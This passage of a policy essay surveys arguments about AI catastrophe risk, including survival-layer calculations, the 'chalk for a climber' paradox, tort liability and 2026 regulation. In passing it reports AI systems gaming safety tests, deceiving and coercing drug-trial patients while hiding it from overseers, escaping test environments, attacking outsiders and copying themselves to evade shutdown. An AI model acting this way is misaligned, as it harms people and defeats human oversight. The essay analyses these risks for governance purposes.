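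Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, make a similar calculation with four layers. Humanity survives if extremely powerful AI proves too hard to build, if people ban it, if its goals give it no reason to destroy humanity, or if people can reliably detect and disable any AI that has such a reason. If each layer has a 50% chance of working when the earlier ones have failed, the risk of destruction is about 6%. At 10% for each layer, the risk is 66%, and at 90% it is one in 10,000. Because the chances of failure multiply, people who disagree about each layer can disagree far more about the total risk.

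The philosopher Leonard Dung objected that the list leaves out other ways to survive, such as well-behaved AI systems restraining the rest, so the method gives only an upper limit on the risk. In their reply to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accepted this in principle but doubted that they had overestimated it by much.

### A remedy for each cause

Testing, backups and incident reports work well against accidents because faulty equipment cannot deliberately conceal its faults. If a valve sticks once in a thousand uses, enough tests will reveal the problem, and an independent backup will usually work when the valve sticks. Reporting the fault lets other companies fix their own valves. Such a report might have prevented the accident at Three Mile Island.

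If the danger comes from an AI's goals, the AI may recognise safety tests and pass them. If it comes from competition, companies may use better engineering to launch more often. If engineers halve the risk of catastrophe from each launch, from 2% to 1%, but companies then make 30 launches between them instead of 10, the total risk rises from about 18% to 26%.

Alignment research addresses AI-directed harm by trying to remove an AI's reason to seek power, while limits on capability remove its means. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that humanity could survive alongside an AI that was merely indifferent to people. They doubt this would last, because if such an AI left for space, laboratories would build another that they could use. They also suggest treating AI systems as partners and giving them rights, to reduce their reasons for conflict. If AI systems turn out to have no lasting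 goals of their own, such rights would not make anyone safer and could make it harder to hold the systems' owners responsible.

If the danger comes from people who use AI, successful alignment could make things worse, because an AI that does whatever its owner wants would also obey a would-be dictator. Alignment also would not stop gradual replacement, which could happen even if every AI served its customers faithfully. Limiting AI's capabilities would help in more cases, since weaker AI is also less useful to a terrorist. But if AI was never going to seek power, people would have given up some of its benefits for much less protection than they expected.

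When a developer knowingly gambles, prevention calls for a different approach, because the developer keeps the profits while everyone shares the danger. Liability makes the developer pay for more of the harm, a licence gives the decision to a public authority, and a vote gives it to the people at risk. If the developer has missed the danger, a licence helps only if officials can see it.

The threat of a lawsuit won't deter someone who wants AI to replace humanity, because no court would be left to award damages if they succeeded. Stopping such a person takes controls inside the laboratory, such as a rule that several people must approve each release. Public consent matters more when someone openly proposes handing authority to AI, but a vote is a poor safeguard if it gives up the power to vote again.

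Treaties and common rules suit dangers caused by competition because they change what each competitor can expect the others to do. In the two-laboratory example, a laboratory that feared its rival would race might stop if inspectors could confirm that the rival had stopped too. The rules have to cover all the main competitors. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne think that a ban in Europe alone would barely reduce the danger, because the United States and China would carry on.

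A treaty can also end the race without preventing the catastrophe. If nobody knows how to align a powerful AI, a single laboratory with no competitors could still build one that kills everyone. The extra time the treaty provided would help only if researchers used it to solve the problem or governments used it to extend the ban. And if the treaty ended the race by giving one project a monopoly, that project's leaders could seize power more easily.

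To prevent gradual replacement, people would need sources of influence that do not depend on their work. They could own shares in AI-run companies, keep a legal right to overrule AI decisions, and limit how much those companies may spend on politics. These safeguards would be nearly useless against an AI that took control within a week, since it would have no reason to respect a shareholders' vote. If AI was never going to replace humanity, wider ownership could still be worthwhile, but rules that kept people in charge of every decision would have slowed work for little benefit.

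### Chalk for a doomed climber

Some philosophers have asked whether safety work could itself make a catastrophe worse. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, subtitled "A Climb to Armageddon?", imagine a climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks a bystander for chalk. The chalk would help her climb higher but would not prevent the fall, so she might die instead of breaking a few bones. They argue that safety work may do the same for AI:

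1. Sooner or later, a safety failure will occur, such as one that kills 10,000 people.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse things can be expected to go.
3. Safety work delays the first failure until AI is more powerful.
4. Nobody should do something that they expect to make things worse.

If all four premises are true, people should stop working on AI safety. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne present the argument as a puzzle and challenge readers who dislike the conclusion to say which premise is false. They do not object to sterilising surgical instruments, because sterilised instruments do not become more dangerous over time.

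An optimist would reject premise 1, arguing that safety could improve faster than the danger grows. The counterargument is that every safeguard relies on fallible people or machines, and that near-perfect safety requires far more precision than destruction does. Even if safety and danger grew at the same rate on average, danger would sometimes be ahead, and one such period could be enough to cause extinction.

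Others would accept that failure is coming and try to limit the damage, as a net does for a climber. The paper grants that handles fixed to the rock might be worth having because the climber could grab them as she fell, even though they would also help her get higher. But it argues that such measures probably couldn't keep up with AI that became ever more powerful.

The argument holds even if failure is not certain. Suppose that without safety work, AI fails early and kills 10,000 people. With safety work, it may never fail, but if it does, it kills 10 million. Safety work then reduces expected deaths only if it has more than a 99.9% chance of preventing failure.

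This calculation assumes that no other disaster follows the early failure. A climber who falls stops climbing, but AI developers can return to work and make the next model more powerful. If they do, neglecting safety could lead to 10,000 deaths now and 10 million later. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne discuss a similar objection, in which a terrorist plans to blow up a village, then a town, then a city, and only the village can be saved. Saving the village means that the first successful attack is the larger one on the town, but it is obviously right to save it. They reply that nobody can be sure that an AI catastrophe will come whatever people do, and that an early disaster might lead people to protect themselves better. They concede that this makes the overall effect of safety work complicated.

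Premise 2 therefore depends largely on whether people would stop, or at least learn, after a small disaster. OpenAI paused some of its training after the incidents of summer 2026 and later resumed it. Those incidents killed nobody, however, so they are weak evidence of how people would react to 10,000 deaths.

The argument also counts against some kinds of safety work more than others. A filter that hides small failures, and so lets a laboratory sell a riskier model, is like the chalk. A limit on capability is more like an order to stay below four feet. The paper mentions bans on some AI research and restrictions on hardware as possible conclusions.

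### Would a smaller disaster make people stop?

*AI Survival Stories* describes three things that might lead humanity to ban dangerous AI: an accident, careful reflection, and persuasion by AI itself. An accident could convince people that the danger is real and give governments an obvious thing to ban. Small accidents are unlikely to do this, and ones big enough to do it are rarer. People would also have to see that AI was responsible and that no simple fix would prevent another accident.

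The Hindenburg disaster of 1937 helped end passenger airship travel, and the accident at Three Mile Island made it much harder to build reactors in the United States. But travellers could take aeroplanes instead of airships, and France went on building reactors. Car crashes kill over a million people a year, but they haven't led countries to ban cars.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne imagine that in 2030 a safety device stops an AI from destroying a city. Because the city survives, nobody restricts AI, and in 2040 a more powerful system gets past the same device and destroys humanity. They conclude that safety researchers should work to prevent accidents but also prepare to use an accident or near miss to secure a ban, a strategy they call "accident leveraging".

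The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh doubts that this would work for dangers that build up slowly. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that ran short of cash could borrow from other banks, so their failures did not prompt stricter rules until the whole system was fragile. She suggests testing society's resilience directly, as central banks now do when they use stress tests to check whether a bank could survive a sudden shock.

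Vredenburgh also objects on moral grounds that a regulator who keeps safety rules weak in the hope of a useful accident treats the people it harms as a mere means of saving others. Replying to other critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne write that they favour making use of accidents, not causing or allowing them. That would answer Vredenburgh's objection as far as it concerns what people do after an accident. It is harder to reconcile with their original paper, where they suggested that believers in the strategy may have reason to prefer liability to licensing because liability prevents fewer accidents.

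The philosophers Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred think unrest over lost jobs might lead to a ban instead. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne answer that such unrest has usually only delayed new machines, with exceptions such as New Jersey, which still bars drivers from pumping their own petrol. Unemployed Americans also have little influence on policy in China, and the more widely companies use AI, the harder it becomes to give up.

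The events of 2026 fit the sceptical view fairly well. Anthropic at first blamed its incidents mainly on faulty operations, which suggested that better operations could prevent them. Governments responded with audits, draft laws and investigations, but no country banned more powerful AI.

### Making developers pay for near misses

An accident can also change developers' behaviour by costing them money. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, notes that developers do not pay for the risks they impose on others. The usual remedy, making them pay damages, fails for the worst harms because after a catastrophe the company might be bankrupt or there might be no courts. Weil would therefore let juries make companies pay for catastrophes that nearly happened.

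In his example, an AI that runs a drug trial recruits patients by deceiving and coercing them, and hides this from its overseers. The drug does $100,000 of harm to each of 100 patients. A jury finds that deploying this AI also carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which is an expected loss of $2 billion. Each patient would then receive $20 million in punitive damages as well as the $100,000.

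Weil combines this with strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm even if it took reasonable care. Strict liability gives developers a reason to look for new safety methods, whereas a duty of reasonable care only requires them to use established ones. He would also require developers to carry more insurance the more dangerous a model's capabilities might be. A company that could not persuade an insurer to cover it would have to find enough capital of its own or not deploy the model. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) suggests putting part of the punitive damages into a fund for AI safety. Courts or legislatures would have to change the law first, because punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness.

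The incentive is too weak if near misses rarely happen. Suppose that only one in ten systems with this level of risk causes a smaller harm that ends in court. A developer would then expect to pay $200 million for imposing a $2 billion risk. Weil acknowledges this problem, and in an online discussion he also conceded that companies might fix the small failures without doing much about the large danger. He would award these damages only to the extent that the cheapest ways of preventing the small harm would also have reduced the risk of catastrophe.

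Insurers also could not cover the risk of extinction. If each life is worth $10 million, a 0.2% chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of $160 trillion, more than the world produces in a year. Requiring full insurance would therefore amount to a ban. A ban may be the right outcome, but legislators should debate it openly as one.

Weil also admits that liability does not cover all the harm that competition causes. If Meta published a model that helped Chinese laboratories catch up, OpenAI might respond by rushing out something harmful, and no court would hold Meta liable for the harm. Liability in one country also does little to restrain developers in another, unless a treaty makes each country's courts enforce the other's judgments.

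### Preparing for whatever goes wrong

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that officials can identify dangerous AI in advance. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) argues that people should expect AI to spread gradually and remain under human control, like earlier technologies. They call catastrophic misalignment speculative, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. They compare it to an asteroid that seemed in early 2025 to have a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until better measurements ruled out an impact.

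Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage from shocks of any kind. A request for a persuasive email looks the same to a model whether it comes from a marketer or a fraudster, but email filters and secure browsers can stop the fraud. Checks on people who order dangerous biological materials work whether or not AI helped the buyer. Narayanan and Kapoor expect such defences to give some protection against misaligned AI as well.

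"AI as Normal Technology" opposes nonproliferation, the policy of keeping powerful AI in a few hands through licences, export controls or bans on open models (which anyone can download). As training becomes cheaper, governments would need increasingly harsh measures to enforce it. The policy would also leave many products relying on the same few models, so one flaw could affect them all, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

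People who fear an uncontrollable superintelligence want few organisations to have powerful AI, while people who fear concentrated power want many to have it. Narayanan and Kapoor think a compromise between the two is unlikely to work. They recommend "no regret" policies that would help no matter which group is right, such as early warning systems, legal protection for whistleblowers and research on AI risks. They would also cautiously encourage open models and competition, while being ready to change course.

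It would be hard to change course on open models, because nobody can recall a model once people have copied it. Narayanan and Kapoor are also confident that an AI that misread its instructions would fail in minor tasks before anyone trusted it with important ones. The incidents of summer 2026 partly support this, because developers discovered the behaviour during testing, but by then the agents had already attacked outsiders.

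In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor write that resilience also matters for more diffuse risks. But it may be a poor defence against gradual replacement, in which institutions keep working while people lose control of them.

### Laws and promises in 2026

Most current policy addresses accidents, AI-directed harm and knowing gambles. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that they had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are not due until a month later.

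*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares three major proposals before Congress. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, while the MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, although most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

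The government has already blocked models without needing any of these laws. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. In October an analysis in Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice.

The European Union has binding rules for AI providers. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026), the European Commission gained these powers on 2 August. The maximum fine is 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. That might not deter a developer hoping to win the race, so the power to restrict sales may matter more. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal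 investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month, over agents that had escaped their test environments. Some lawyers argue that the law exempts such testing as research.

In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the British Prime Minister's Office proposed an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. Britain will promote the compact while chairing the G20 in 2027.

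Companies have also set rules for themselves. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) introduced safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. OpenAI now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before its release.

| Measure | Causes it mainly addresses | Main gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **White House accord** | Accidents, AI-directed harm | Companies can withdraw |
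| **FRONTIER Act** | Accidents, AI-directed harm | No binding safety standards |
| **MONITOR Act** | Knowing gambles | Does not bind foreign rivals at home |
| **SAFE AI Act** | Knowing gambles, AI-directed harm, some competition | Slow to start |
| **EU enforcement powers** | Accidents, knowing gambles | May not cover tests before release |
| **Manchester Compact** | Competition, gradual replacement | Only a proposal, with no stated limit on speed |
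| **OpenAI's safety cases** | Accidents, AI-directed harm | OpenAI judges its own case |

The classification is rough, since an auditor who finds an accidental fault may also find that a manager knew about it. Still, none of these measures was designed mainly for gradual replacement, and none deals directly with planned succession. The Manchester Compact comes closest to addressing both, because a firm international rule on human oversight would limit what companies could hand over to AI. Only the SAFE AI Act provides for limits on the speed of progress, and they would apply in just one country.

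### Measures that work for several causes

Incident reporting helps under nearly every explanation. Engineers can fix the faults it reveals, and researchers can see whether AI agents keep looking for ways around safeguards. A developer that has received the reports cannot claim it was unaware of the danger. If rivals share their reports, each can better judge whether the other is being careful. Reports would reveal gradual replacement only if they also covered ordinary operations, such as how often people still overrule the AI that manages a company.

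Outside inspectors with access to laboratories are similarly useful. They can find neglected faults and check whether a company is complying with a treaty, and employees can go to them if they think their bosses are risking other people's lives. But inspectors who test only the finished model may miss an AI that behaves well when it recognises a test. They also need to see training records and the unexplained alarms that staff dismissed.

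Stopping a system quickly limits the damage, whether it is malfunctioning or has begun an attack. OpenAI says it can now halt a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. A fast stop does not help if nobody notices the problem, if the AI has already copied itself elsewhere, or if managers refuse to give the order because a rival is about to launch. Managers would be less likely to refuse if rivals shared a rule on when to stop.

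Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would also address conditions that weaken every layer of defence, such as poor cooperation between countries. In the deadliest accident in aviation, two airliners collided on a runway in Tenerife in 1977. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted so many planes to Tenerife that they blocked the usual route to the runway, so the two airliners had to taxi along the runway itself. A war or trade dispute could likewise end AI inspections between rival countries, just when each had the most reason to fear that the other would launch first.
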